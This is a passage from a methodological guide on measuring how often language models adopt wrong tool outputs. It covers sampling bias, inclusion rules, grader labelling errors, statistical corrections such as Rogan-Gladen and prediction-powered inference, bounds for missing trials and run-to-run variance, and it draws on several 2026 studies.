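This share equals the true rate, 1 − *f*, only when *x* = *y*. The share also rises as the tool improves. With a calculator that is right 99% of the time, the same model would appear to ignore the tool 91% of the time, judged by its wrong answers alone. Following such a tool rarely produces an error, so nearly all the errors come from ignoring it.

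### The audit of 32,000 maths cases

Readers could easily make this mistake with a large audit by Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), *When to Trust Tools?*, which studied open models that write and run Python code while solving maths problems. They used a language model to check more than 32,000 cases for contradictions between the solving model's reasoning and the output of its code. The two conflicted in 40% to 60% of the wrong answers, and in over half of those conflicts the solving model followed its own reasoning. Xu and colleagues conclude that models tend to trust their own reasoning over their tools.

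That conclusion doesn't follow from the wrong answers alone. In the calculator example, the figure is 49% even though the model follows its tool in four conflicts out of five, and a slightly better calculator would raise it above half. The models in the audit may have favoured their own reasoning, but readers would need the results for right and wrong answers together to tell. Xu and colleagues counted conflicts in right answers separately and included them in their chart, but they base their argument on the wrong answers.

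They don't explain how they drew the 32,000 cases, such as how many came from each model or how they balanced right and wrong answers, so readers can't assume that the cases mirror normal use and combine the two groups into an overall rate. Another problem is that the instructions gave the language model judging the cases both the correct answer and the tested model's final answer. The judge could therefore tell which answers were wrong before deciding what the tested model had trusted.

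The audit's narrower result is more reliable. Xu and colleagues label a wrong answer "Tool Ignored" when the code's output was correct but the model disregarded it. These cases made up at least 15% of the errors in every combination of four models and four problem sets. Calculating that share requires no data on right answers. It suggests how many errors the models might have avoided by accepting a correct result, but not how often they ignored one.

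Xu and colleagues also tested a remedy on all the problems, which avo, ided selecting them by outcome. Their method measures how confident the model was in each token of its code. If the average confidence is at least 0.96, the method inserts a sentence telling the model to believe the result. Otherwise, it inserts one telling the model to reconsider. Average accuracy rose by 4.1 to 7.5 points, depending on the model, which is better evidence that the models had been failing to use correct results. But accuracy fell when the threshold was so low that the model always trusted the code. The models were therefore right to doubt some of the results, as one would expect, because they wrote the code themselves and it may contain mistakes.

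An evaluator who wants to estimate the overall rate from transcripts should sample both right and wrong answers. If reading them all takes too long, the evaluator can sample the two groups at different rates, as long as the estimate corrects for the difference. In 10,000 trials of the calculator example, 1,100 conflicts end in wrong answers and 2,300 in right ones. Reading one in ten of the first group would turn up about 54 cases of the model trusting itself, and reading one in twenty of the second would turn up about 7. The estimate is then (54 × 10 + 7 × 20) ÷ 3,400 = 20%, which is the true rate.

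### An inclusion rule written before the run

Most of these decisions look reasonable after the fact whichever way they go, so an evaluator who has already seen the results can easily pick the version that suits a favoured conclusion. Writing the rule first prevents that. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* goes part of the way with its frozen task list and an automatic test before data collection. The test confirmed on every task that fault-free runs stayed free of planted faults, that each fault occurred exactly once, and that a silent wrong value changed only what the model received. A rule for the calculator experiment might read:

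1. The list of multiplications is final before the first trial. No item leaves it because of how a model answered.
2. All conditions use the same provider, decoding settings and token limit, and alternate in time. The limit is high enough that fewer than 1% of responses in a pilot reach it.
3. A trial counts as exposed only if the log shows the planted value in the model's input.
4. The evaluator repeats a trial, at most twice, only if it failed before the model produced any output. The log keeps every attempt.
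5. An exposed trial without a final answer stays in the denominator under its own label, "no answer", and the evaluator doesn't repeat it.
6. If a trial times out, the grader scores the final answer if the model had already given one. Otherwise, rule 5 applies.
7. If more than 5% of the trials in any condition are still missing after the repeats, the evaluator fixes the cause and runs all the conditions again.
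8. The report gives the number of trials at each stage, for each model and condition.

The 1% and 5% limits are matters of judgment, and a small test may need looser ones. Their exact values matter less than whether the evaluator chooses them without knowing which model they will help.

Suppose the evaluator schedules 400 trials with a planted error. Twelve fail during set-up and succeed when repeated. In 40 trials, the model never calls the calculator, which leaves 360 exposed trials. Of these, 216 end with the planted value, 126 with another answer and 18 with no answer. Under the rule, the adoption rate is 216 ÷ 360 = 60%. Leaving out the trials without an answer would give 63%, and dividing by all 400 would give 54%. Readers can use the counts to calculate either alternative and how far the 18 missing answers might have moved the rate.

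## Labelling answers that follow a tool error

The 60% adoption rate in the last example assumes that the grader labelled all 360 answers correctly. A grader may attribute an answer to a tool error when the tool was right or had no influence on the answer. It may also miss answers that did come from a wrong tool output.

### Answers that only look like adoptions

The table gives an example of each way this can happen. "Tool's value" means the wrong value that the tool returned.

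| What happened | Example | Likely mistake | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer key is wrong | The key gives 17 × 24 as 480. The calculator returns 408, and the model answers 408 | The grader treats 408 as a wrong return that the model adopted | Return: correct. Answer: correct value |
| The planted value is another name for the right answer | The right answer is "Mumbai". The planted value is "Bombay", and the model answers "Bombay" | The grader records an adoption | Return: correct. Answer: correct value |
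| The planted value rounds to the right answer | The correct result is 0.0042, but the calculator returns 0.0044. The model has to give three decimals and answers 0.004 | The grader records an adoption | Return: wrong. Answer: cannot tell |
| The model makes the same mistake unaided | A search result names Sydney as Australia's capital. The model answers "Sydney", as it does without searching | The grader blames the tool | Return: wrong. Answer: tool's value |
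| The answer gives both values | The right answer is "Greenland", and the planted value is an invented "Vostara Peninsula". The model answers "Vostara Peninsula, Greenland" | The grader picks one of the two | Return: wrong. Answer: both values |
| The tool crashed, and the answer says so | The model answers, "The calculator timed out, so I can't confirm the product" | The grader records a tool-error answer | Return: loud error. Answer: no answer |

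Evaluators can prevent the first three mistakes by checking the items before the run. Yang and colleagues did this when they extended their code-executor test to word problems from the public set GSM-Hard. They dropped one defective question, 10 problems with revised reference answers, and 29 whose false and correct results were the same when rounded to three decimals. For search, they checked each false answer against the known alternative names of the correct one.

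The Sydney example gets the label "tool's value" because the label describes what the answer contains, not what caused it. The no-tool baseline shows how much the tool contributed. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) measured a similar background rate in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*. They placed a wrong answer in the conversation before a search agent began its work, usually one that the model had given without searching. Qwen3.5 repeated that answer in 10% of runs and Nemotron in 21%. When the conversation didn't contain the answer, the models still gave it in 2% and 3% of runs, respectively.

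The Greenland example comes from Yang and colleagues' grading instructions. Their grader records the value that directly answers the question and ignores asides, so "418 (though I get 408)" counts as 418. "Both values" applies only when neither value is an aside, as in "408 or 418". Someone concerned about any wrong value reaching the user might count such answers as adoptions, so the report should say how many there are.

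After a crash, the model may also work out an answer and get it wrong. If it writes "The calculator timed out, but I get 398", the label is "another value", since no tool returned 398.

Merging these labels can badly misstate how often models adopt a wrong value. In another part of their study, Pagadala and colleagues gave models passages that contained the answer, while a user insisted on a wrong one and asked for confirmation. Without the user's claim, gpt-oss had answered 468 questions correctly from the same passages. With the claim, it no longer answered 67 of them correctly, but it repeated the user's answer on only 19. It declined to answer 34, gave a different wrong answer on 12 and gave no single answer on 2.

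A grader can also find an adoption in text that isn't an answer. In the code task, Yang and colleagues recorded 87 adoptions for Muse-Glimmer-30B, but only 37 of those outputs contained a separate answer addressed to the user. In the other 50, the grader took a value from the stored output, and in four of them it used the last number it could find. Counting only the 37 would lower the model's adoption rate across both error sizes from 4.8% to 2.1%.

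### Adoptions that the grader misses

A wrong tool result can lead to an answer that matches neither the correct value nor the planted one. Suppose a model has to compute 17 × 24 with a faulty calculator that multiplies every result by 1.25. The model asks the calculator for 17 × 20 and receives 425 instead of 340. It then works out 17 × 4 = 68 itself and answers 425 + 68 = 493. A grader that looks only for 408 (the correct answer) and 510 (the planted one) will label 493 "another value", although the error came from the calculator.

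The evaluator can catch such cases by calculating in advance the answer each error would produce. Yang and colleagues did this for tasks in which the model looked up a fact and then used it in a calculation. Their grader compared the final number with the correct result and with the results expected from a wrong fact, a wrong calculation, or both. This method covers only the errors the evaluator anticipated, so someone should also read a sample of the answers labelled "another value".

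Formatting can also cause a grader to miss correct answers. In a synthetic test by Pagadala and colleagues, a small model answered 400 questions with a wrong hint and 400 without one. The grader marked 154 answers correct without the hint and none with it, so the hint appeared to lower accuracy by 38.5 percentage points. Every answer marked wrong contained the right value followed by a source marker, which the prompt had asked for but the grader treated as part of the answer. Once the researchers removed the marker, all 800 answers were correct. The gap appeared because the model had used the marker more often when it received a hint.

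In another run, the grader marked 12 of Nemotron's answers wrong, but a later review found that six of them gave the correct number with a unit or description, such as "115 students". The reviewer was a language model that wasn't blind to the outcomes, so Pagadala and colleagues left the original labels unchanged.

The same flaw would hide cases where the model adopted the tool's wrong value, if the unit or marker followed that value. A grader therefore has to use the same matching rules for the correct value and the wrong one. Under Yang and colleagues' instructions, "1 child" matches "1" whether 1 is the correct value or the planted wrong one, but "over 60" doesn't match "68".

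Software can turn a grader's correct verdict into a wrong label. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes a script that searched a grader's verdicts for the word "CORRECT" and so recorded every "INCORRECT" verdict as "CORRECT". It reported 190 correct answers, none incorrect and 10 retracted, which gave a small model perfect initial accuracy on trivia questions. The researchers noticed the fault because they had already read some of the wrong answers.

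### The grader audit in the overreliance study

Yang and colleagues used a language model, Qwen3.5-27B, as the grader for their search and sub-agent tasks. Three people then labelled a sample of the answers without seeing the grader's labels. The table compares the grader's labels with the majority label from the three people.

| Task and majority label | Grader: adopted | Grader: not adopted |
|---|---|---|
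| Search: adopted | 28 | 3 |
| Search: not adopted | 0 | 169 |
| Sub-agent: adopted | 25 | 5 |
| Sub-agent: not adopted | 2 | 94 |

In the search task, the grader agreed with people on 197 of 200 answers (98.5%). It had no false positives and found 28 of the 31 adoptions (90%). In the sub-agent task, it agreed on 119 of 126 answers (94.4%) and found 25 of the 30 adoptions (83%). Because the samples contained so few adoptions, the 95% confidence intervals for these detection rates are wide, at about 75% to 97% for search and 66% to 93% for the sub-agent.

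A high agreement rate can hide missed adoptions because it weights every answer equally, and most answers in these samples weren't adoptions. A grader that labelled none of the 200 search answers as adoptions would have matched the human labels on 169 of them (84.5%) while missing all 31 adoptions.

Agreement also depends on how common adoptions are. The search grader's 98.5% agreement comes from a sample in which 15.5% of answers were adoptions. The average adoption rate for plausible search errors was 68%. At that rate, a grader that found 90% of adoptions and had no false positives would agree with people on about 93% of answers.

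Many studies also report Cohen's kappa, which adjusts agreement for the amount expected by chance. Yang and colleagues' search grader has a kappa of 0.94. A grader with three false positives and no misses would also score 0.94, so kappa doesn't show whether the errors raise or lower the adoption rate.

The three people chose three different labels for 29 of the 155 answers in the sub-agent audit, so Yang and colleagues left those 29 out of the comparison. People reached a majority on all 200 search answers, so deciding whether a summary repeats a false claim is evidently harder than matching a name or a date.

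The three labels differed for each of the 29 answers, so at most one person can have chosen "adopted" for any of them. If Yang and colleagues had reduced the labels to "adopted" and "not adopted", all 29 would have had a majority for "not adopted". The grader would still have found 25 of 30 adoptions, but any of the 29 it had marked "adopted" would have been false positives. Depending on how many there were, agreement over all 155 answers would have been between 77% and 95%.

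Other audits also found lopsided errors. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a language model grading answers to legal questions agreed with people on 88.3% of the answers. It rejected another 10.8% that people had accepted, and accepted the remaining 0.9%, which people had rejected. Accuracy was therefore 62.1% by the model's grades, compared with 72.0% by people's. Some of the answers the model rejected were factually consistent with the reference but less specific.

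The errors can also go in the opposite direction within one study. Yang and colleagues used a different grader to find places where a model's reasoning mentioned a conflict with the tool. When checked against human labels, the grader found 98% of these mentions, but about 16% of the passages it flagged didn't mention a conflict. An audit of one label is therefore weak evidence of another label's accuracy.

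### When the label on the return is uncertain

When tool errors are accidental, someone has to label the tool's returns as well as the model's answers, and mislabelling the returns changes which trials count towards the tool-following rate.

In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that answers multiple-choice questions about images. The agent was built on a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, and its tools could read text in an image or locate objects. Just before and after each tool call, they asked the model for its best answer so far, as a single letter. The answer changed from wrong to right in 11.8% of the 15,782 calls and from right to wrong in 9.9%.

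To find out how often wrong tool outputs were involved, another vision-language model annotated a sample of 1,000 calls. It labelled 802 of the outputs as checkable against the image. Among those 802 calls, there were 309 in which it labelled the output as wrong and the agent's earlier answer was right. The agent then switched to a wrong answer in 43 of the 309 (13.9%).

Liu and colleagues ran the annotator twice. On 35% of the rows, the two runs disagreed about whether the output was checkable, whether it was correct, or both. If each question has one right answer, at least one run was wrong on each of those rows, so the average error rate of the two runs was at least 17.5%. It could be higher, because both runs may have made the same mistake on other rows.

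The annotator's labels determine which calls are among the 309, and therefore which switches are among the 43, although the switches themselves are identified from the agent's answers before and after each call. Suppose 60 of the 309 outputs were actually correct. If the agent switched to a wrong answer in 3 of those 60 calls, the rate for outputs that were actually wrong would be 40 ÷ 249 = 16%. If it switched in 15 of them, perhaps because the images were hard for both models, the rate would be 28 ÷ 249 = 11%. Wrong outputs that the annotator labelled correct or uncheckable could also raise or lower the rate.

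Even if every label were correct, sampling error alone would give the 13.9% figure a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 18%. The figure is reasonable evidence that agents sometimes abandon a right answer after a wrong tool output, but it is too rough for comparing two agents or predicting how often this happens. Liu and colleagues also treat it as a rough estimate.

The figure isn't an override rate either, because the agent may have switched to a wrong answer that the tool's output didn't support. The forced choice of a letter also ruled out "both" and "I can't tell".

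In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues wrote the tool messages themselves, so they didn't need an annotator model to judge which ones were wrong. They took images that contained an object according to existing labels, and gave the model a message saying that a detector either had or hadn't found it. The model's average probability of saying that the object was visible was 99.3% with the correct message and 14.2% with the false one.

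### A labelling procedure

The following procedure keeps the label on the return separate from the label on the answer:

1. Label each return as "correct", "wrong", "loud error" or "cannot tell" before reading the answer. For planted errors, use the list of planted values. For other returns, use a source that doesn't depend on the tool.
2. Give the grader the question, the final answer and two candidate values called A and B, one correct and one wrong. Put them in random order, and don't reveal which is correct or what the tool returned.
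3. Have the grader choose "A", "B", "both values", "another value", "no answer" or "cannot tell". A script then converts A and B into "correct value" and "tool's value".
4. Compare the number of answers under each label with a few dozen answers read by hand, and look for impossible totals.
5. Have people label a random sample from each class of answer, without seeing the grader's label or the condition.

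If the grader isn't told the condition, the condition can't bias it toward the adoption label. Yang and colleagues partly did this for the sub-agent task by withholding the condition's name and having the grader compare each summary with the true and the false claim in separate steps. But they told their search grader which value was planted, and its instructions ruled out the adoption label when there was no planted value to compare. A grader with those instructions can't measure how often a model gives the planted value unaided, so step 2 should use the same two values in every condition, including runs without the tool.

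Blinding has limits because the grader may recognise the correct value from its own knowledge, which may be out of date. Yang and colleagues told their search grader to judge only which of the values the answer gave, not what was true in the world.

"Cannot tell" should remain a label in the results. Yang and colleagues' search grader could mark an answer as unresolvable but still had to give its best guess, and a table of final labels doesn't show which ones were guesses. Keeping the label shows how much the unclear answers could change the adoption rate. If 216 of 360 answers give the tool's value and 10 are unclear, the rate lies between 60% and 63%.

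Labels for partly right answers need especially clear rules. In *A-TMA* (2026), a person labelled 100 outputs on a sheet that hid the grader's labels and the method behind each output. The person and the grader agreed on 80% of outputs with three labels ("correct", "partially correct" and "incorrect"), but on 93% when "correct" and "partially correct" were combined. The boundary between "both values" and "tool's value" is likely to cause similar disagreements, so the instructions should include examples of each.

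The human check should include answers from each of the grader's classes. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) checked 225 answers that the grader had marked correct and 225 that it had marked incorrect. People disagreed with the grader on 22 of the answers marked correct and 9 of those marked incorrect, which shows that the grader was too lenient more often than too strict.

Evaluators then have to scale the results to the size of each class. Suppose a grader labels 200 of 1,000 answers as adoptions and 800 as non-adoptions, and people check 100 from each class. They confirm all 100 adoptions but find 5 missed adoptions among the 100 non-adoptions. Agreement in the sample is 97.5%, but 5% of 800 is 40 missed adoptions, so the grader found only about 200 of 240 adoptions, or 83%. Even if people had found no missed adoptions in the sample, there could still have been about 24 among the 800 (the upper limit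 of a 95% confidence interval).

Each condition and each model needs its own sample too, since grader errors may be more common in some than in others. *SciIntBench* (2026), which tested whether models comply with norms of research integrity, drew 200 responses for each of five ways of phrasing a request. People agreed least with the graders, and with each other, on covert requests. If a grader misses more adoptions in trials with a warning prompt than in trials without one, the warning will seem more effective than it is.

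If the check uncovers a fault, the evaluator can correct the grading instructions and regrade the stored answers without rerunning the model. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, generating the transcripts took hours, but regrading them took only minutes. After any change to the instructions, people should check a fresh sample, because the evaluator has fitted the new instructions to the mistakes in the old sample.

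## Calculating how far errors shift the measured rate

An evaluator who knows how many trials are faulty and how often the grader errs can use simple arithmetic to calculate how far the measured rate is from the true rate.

### The measured rate as a weighted average

A sample can contain several kinds of trial, and each kind affects the measured rate in proportion to its share of the sample:

measured rate = *w*₁*m*₁ + *w*₂*m*₂ + *w*₃*m*₃ + …

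Here *w* is the share of counted trials that are of a given kind, and *m* is the share of trials of that kind in which the recorded answer matches what the tool returned.

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 trials on record as having a wrong return. In 800 of them the return really was wrong and the model gave a final answer. In another 100 the answer key was wrong and the return was correct, and the model's answer matches it in 95. The last 100 ended in a timeout or a cut-off response, so they contain no match. If *r* is the true adoption rate in the 800 valid trials, then

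measured rate = 0.8 × *r* + 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.8*r* + 0.095

| True adoption rate | Measured rate | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 65.5% | −4.5 |
| 40% | 41.5% | +1.5 |
| 20% | 25.5% | +5.5 |

The error in the measured rate is 0.095 − 0.2*r*, where *r* is the true rate. It is zero when *r* is 47.5%, which is also the match rate among the 200 faulty trials (95 out of 200). Faulty trials move the measured rate towards 47.5%, so it is too low when the true rate is above 47.5% and too high when the true rate is below it. They also reduce the measured difference between models. If one model adopts 70% of wrong returns and another adopts 20%, their true rates are 50 points apart, but their measured rates are only 40 points apart.

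Fixing only one of the two faults can make the measured rate less accurate. At a true rate of 40%, the measured 41.5% is nearly right because the faults almost cancel. If the evaluator removes only the 100 unfinished trials, 415 matches remain among 900 trials, and the measured rate rises to 46.1%.

The number of faulty trials can also differ between models. Suppose a second model also adopts 40% of wrong returns, but spends longer checking them and runs out of time in 200 trials. It has 700 valid trials, so its measured rate is 0.7 × 40% + 9.5% = 37.5%. Its rate of adopting wrong returns appears to be 4 points lower than the first model's, although the two rates are the same when the models finish.

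An evaluator who can identify the faulty trials should correct the labels and recount. The formula is more useful to someone who has only a published rate and the number of faulty trials of each kind. In this example, they can calculate the true rate as (measured rate − 0.095) ÷ 0.8.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

The same reasoning applies to a grader that mislabels answers. Two numbers describe its accuracy:

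sensitivity = adoptions that the grader labels as adoptions ÷ all adoptions

specificity = non-adoptions that the grader labels as non-adoptions ÷ all non-adoptions

The two kinds of trial are now true adoptions and true non-adoptions, so

measured rate = sensitivity × *r* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *r*)

Solving for *r* gives

*r* = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

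This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it when a language model grades the answers.

If the true adoption rate is 40% and the grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98, it correctly counts 36 of every 40 adoptions and wrongly counts 1.2 of every 60 non-adoptions as adoptions, so the measured rate is 37.2%. The correction recovers the true rate: (0.372 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.40.

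Like faulty trials, grading errors can shift the rate either way. Lee and colleagues show that the bias changes sign when the true rate equals

(1 − specificity) ÷ (2 − sensitivity − specificity)

For this grader, the errors cancel out when the true adoption rate is 0.02 ÷ 0.12, or about 17%. The measured rate is too low when the true rate is above 17%, because missed adoptions outnumber false ones, and too high when the true rate is below it.

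An evaluator may need to make both corrections. If this grader labelled all 1,000 trials in the earlier example with the same error rates, the measured rate would fall from 41.5% to 0.88 × 41.5% + 2% = 38.5%. The evaluator has to correct for the grader first, which restores the 41.5%, and then for the faulty trials, which gives 40%.

### What the correction does to a published rate

Yang and colleagues found an average adoption rate of 68.0% for plausible search errors. In the human check, their grader found 28 of 31 adoptions and had no false positives. Taken at face value, those counts give a sensitivity of 0.903 and a specificity of 1, so the corrected rate is 68.0% ÷ 0.903, or about 75%.

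The confidence interval for sensitivity is wide, about 75% to 97%, which puts the corrected rate between roughly 70% and 91%. Specificity affects the corrected rate much less here. If the grader wrongly labelled 2% of non-adoptions as adoptions, the corrected rate would still be about 75%.

Yang and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 65.3% to 70.7% for the 68.0% rate. That interval is too narrow to include the uncertainty about the grader's sensitivity, which alone spreads the corrected rate over about 20 percentage points.

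The 75% is an illustration, not a better estimate of the adoption rate, because the researchers stratified the checked sample, drawing set numbers of answers from different groups. If the grader finds adoptions more easily in some groups than in others, its sensitivity in this sample differs from its sensitivity across all the plausible errors.

The lowest sensitivity in the range, 75%, can't apply to every model. GPT-5.4-nano had a measured adoption rate of 83.4%, and dividing this by 0.75 gives an impossible true rate of 111%. Assuming the grader had no false positives, it must have found more than 75% of that model's adoptions.

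### How many human labels the correction needs

The correction removes bias but widens the confidence interval, because the sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. For large samples, Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as

[*m*(1 − *m*)/*n* + (1 − *r*)² × *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*n*₀ + *r*² × *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*n*₁] ÷ (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)²

where *m* is the measured rate in *n* graded trials, *r* is the corrected rate, *q*₁ is the sensitivity from *n*₁ human-labelled adoptions, and *q*₀ is the specificity from *n*₀ human-labelled non-adoptions.

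If the grader's 37.2% comes from 1,000 independent trials, the uncorrected 95% interval is about 37.2% ± 3.0 points. If people labelled 50 adoptions and 50 non-adoptions to measure the grader's accuracy, the corrected interval is 40% ± 5.7 points. Even an unlimited number of trials would only reduce that margin to 4.6 points, because the 100 human labels account for most of the uncertainty.

Lee and colleagues simulated a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, using 1,000 graded answers and 200 human labels. The corrected interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while the uncorrected interval almost never did, except near the point where the bias changes sign.

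Small samples of human labels can make the correction useless. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated the specificity for one catalogue from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. If a grader mislabels one of three non-adoptions, its estimated specificity is 67% and its estimated false-adoption rate is 33%. The formula then makes any measured rate below 33% negative.

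Comparisons need even more labels. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected the rates for two conditions separately, with 48 labelled rows for each. The interval for the difference ran from −14.6 to +19.7 points, so the data couldn't show which condition had the higher rate.

A weak grader causes a similar problem, because the correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) points out that when sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the formula fails because it divides by zero. Such a grader is equally likely to label a response an adoption whether or not it is one, so its labels contain no information about the true rate.

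The human labels can be wrong too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) notes that the estimated sensitivity then measures agreement with the human labeller rather than with the truth. In the search example, suppose that people had wrongly labelled as adoptions two of the three cases that the grader seemed to miss. The sensitivity would rise to 28 ÷ 29, and the corrected adoption rate would fall from 75% to 70%.

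### When error rates don't transfer

The Rogan-Gladen correction also fails when the evaluator uses grader error rates measured on answers unlike the ones being scored. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) measured graders' error rates on a full test set and applied them to easier subsets. This overcorrected the scores, because the graders made fewer mistakes on the easier items.

A grader's accuracy may also depend on how long a trial is. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of three graders that judged whether web agents had succeeded. The graders recognised 84% to 88% of successes in the shortest third of runs but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. A sensitivity measured on the short runs would have been much too high for the long ones, though the analysis doesn't establish that length itself caused the drop.

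When a grader makes errors at the same rates under two conditions, the errors only shrink the measured difference between them. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives the example of a grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, which multiplies any true difference by 0.85. Dividing the measured difference by 0.85 recovers the true one. If the error rates differ between the conditions, the measured rates can differ even when the true rates are the same.

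For example, suppose a model adopts 40% of wrong returns both with and without a warning in the prompt. With the warning, its answers contain more caveats, so the grader's sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.80, while its specificity stays at 0.98. The measured rates are 37.2% without the warning and 33.2% with it, so the warning appears to reduce adoption by 4 points. An evaluator who corrects both rates with the average sensitivity of 0.85 gets 42.4% and 37.6%. This increases the false effect to 4.8 points, because the correction divides the difference by 0.83.

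Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much larger distortion in real data. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions, and two graders assessed the answers. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead when Mistral Large was the grader.

| Method | Estimated lead in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
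| No correction | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

Using the same error rates for both models moved the already wrong estimate further from the true value, and the interval still excluded zero. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval was too wide to be useful. The grader barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, with a sensitivity and specificity that added up to only 1.09.

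Error rates can also change between versions of one agent. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, had three language models judge code patches from 35 coding agents and compared their verdicts with the results of software tests. The judges were more likely to accept a failed patch if it came from a more capable agent. One judge, GPT-6 Sol, accepted between 2% and 69% of failed patches, depending on the agent. Across 20 pairs of older and newer configurations, the uncorrected verdicts misjudged the difference in success by 3.8 points on average. Correcting the newer configuration's score with the older one's error rates raised the average error to 19.5 points.

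These studies graded task success, so their figures don't show how much error rates vary for adoption labels.

### Auditing a random sample instead

If people can label a random sample of the trials being evaluated, the evaluator doesn't need to assume constant error rates. A method called prediction-powered inference compares the human and grader labels in that sample and adds the difference to the grader's overall rate. In its simplest form,

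estimated rate = grader's rate in all trials + (human rate in the sample − grader's rate in the sample)

Suppose the grader reports 37.2% adoption in 1,000 trials. In a random sample of 200, people count 82 adoptions (41%) and the grader counts 76 (38%). Adding the 3-point difference to the grader's overall rate gives a corrected estimate of 40.2%.

Lee and colleagues point out that the method gives a wrong estimate if the adoption rate in the sample differs from the rate in the trials it is supposed to represent. In the search audit by Yang and colleagues, for example, people found 31 adoptions in 200 answers and the grader found 28, a difference of 1.5 percentage points. Adding this to 68.0% gives 69.5%, well below the 75% from the Rogan-Gladen correction. The difference is small because the sample contained few adoptions for the grader to miss.

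The choice of method therefore depends on where the human labels come from. If they cover a random sample of the trials being measured, the simple difference works even when the grader's accuracy varies from trial to trial. If they come from other trials, the Rogan-Gladen correction works even when the adoption rate there is different, but only if the grader's error rates are the same in both sets.

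Ameur and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulation with four agents whose runs differed in ways that affected the grader. Using one pair of error rates for all four agents produced biases of up to 24.5 points and never ranked them correctly in 250 repetitions. Random audits kept the bias below 0.3 points. In these audits, each trial had a known chance of selection, and the estimate gave more weight to trials less likely to be selected.

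A random audit doesn't ensure an accurate estimate when the grader is very weak. In Fiedler's biology comparison, an improved form of prediction-powered inference correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times its true lead.

The grader may also save less human work than expected. In the coding study, test results stood in for human labels in an audit of 80 tasks. Adding Li's graders to that audit narrowed the interval for a difference by only 5%. An evaluator with a sizeable random sample of human labels should therefore also calculate the rate from those labels alone.

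### Bounds for missing trials

None of these corrections can recover an answer that doesn't exist. Suppose a tool-following test loses 27% of its trials, about the share that Buchanan and colleagues left out of their Terminal-Bench analysis. If the model adopted 40% of wrong returns in the remaining 73%, the evaluator can calculate two extremes:

lowest possible rate = 0.73 × 40% + 0.27 × 0% = 29%

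highest possible rate = 0.73 × 40% + 0.27 × 100% = 56%

The rate is lowest if the model would have adopted none of the missing wrong returns, and highest if it would have adopted all of them. The gap between these bounds equals the share of wrong returns that are missing, so running more trials narrows the gap only if a smaller share goes missing.

Bounds this wide make most comparisons between models inconclusive. If two models each lose 27% of their trials to tool errors, their ranges overlap unless their rates in the remaining trials differ by at least 37 points.

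Evidence about the missing trials can narrow the range. If reruns of similar trials suggest that the model would have adopted between 20% and 60% of the missing returns, the overall rate lies between 35% and 45%. The report should state that assumption, since the narrower range depends on it.

We can bound the effect of the unfinished trials in the 1,000-trial example in the same way. A model with a true rate of 40% in the 800 valid trials adopted the wrong return in 320 of them. That rate leaves out the 100 unfinished trials. Including them gives a rate of 320 ÷ 900 = 36% if the model would have adopted none of their wrong returns, and 420 ÷ 900 = 47% if it would have adopted all of them.

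Ameur and colleagues use the same approach for trials that exist but that the grader may label unreliably. In their example, the evaluator has no measure of the grader's accuracy for 20% of the runs, so an agent's success rate could be from 44.5% to 64.5%. The true rate is 52.5%. Assuming the grader is as accurate on those runs as on short ones gives 43.1%, which is below the possible range.

These bounds leave out chance. A finite sample adds its own uncertainty at both ends.

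### Variation from run to run

A model can give different answers to the same question, so a second run of the test usually produces a different rate. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this variation with 60,000 runs of coding agents. They combined three models with two agent programs and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

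The lowest and highest of ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. The standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points. A new published score that beats an older one by 2 or 3 points may therefore reflect a lucky run if each agent ran only once.

Scores still varied with the temperature set to zero, which should make the model always pick the most likely token. At that setting, Qwen3-32B scored between 19.8% and 25.2% with one of the agent programs. Bjarnason and colleagues attribute this to small numerical differences in the software and hardware that run the model. In one pair of runs, the first 93 tokens were identical. Then the wording diverged slightly, which led to different search commands, and only one run solved the task.

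The same could happen when a model decides whether to check a calculator's result. But the study measured task success rather than adoption rates, so an evaluator needs repeated runs to measure how much an adoption rate varies.

Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated how many runs each agent needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement at the usual 5% significance level. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, each agent needs about 9 runs to detect a 2-point improvement and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement. These numbers apply to differences on the same 500 tasks.

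### Why repeated runs are not new items

Running 100 questions ten times each produces 1,000 trials but provides less information than running 1,000 different questions once. If the model always accepts the tool's wrong output on a particular question, the second to tenth runs repeat the first result.

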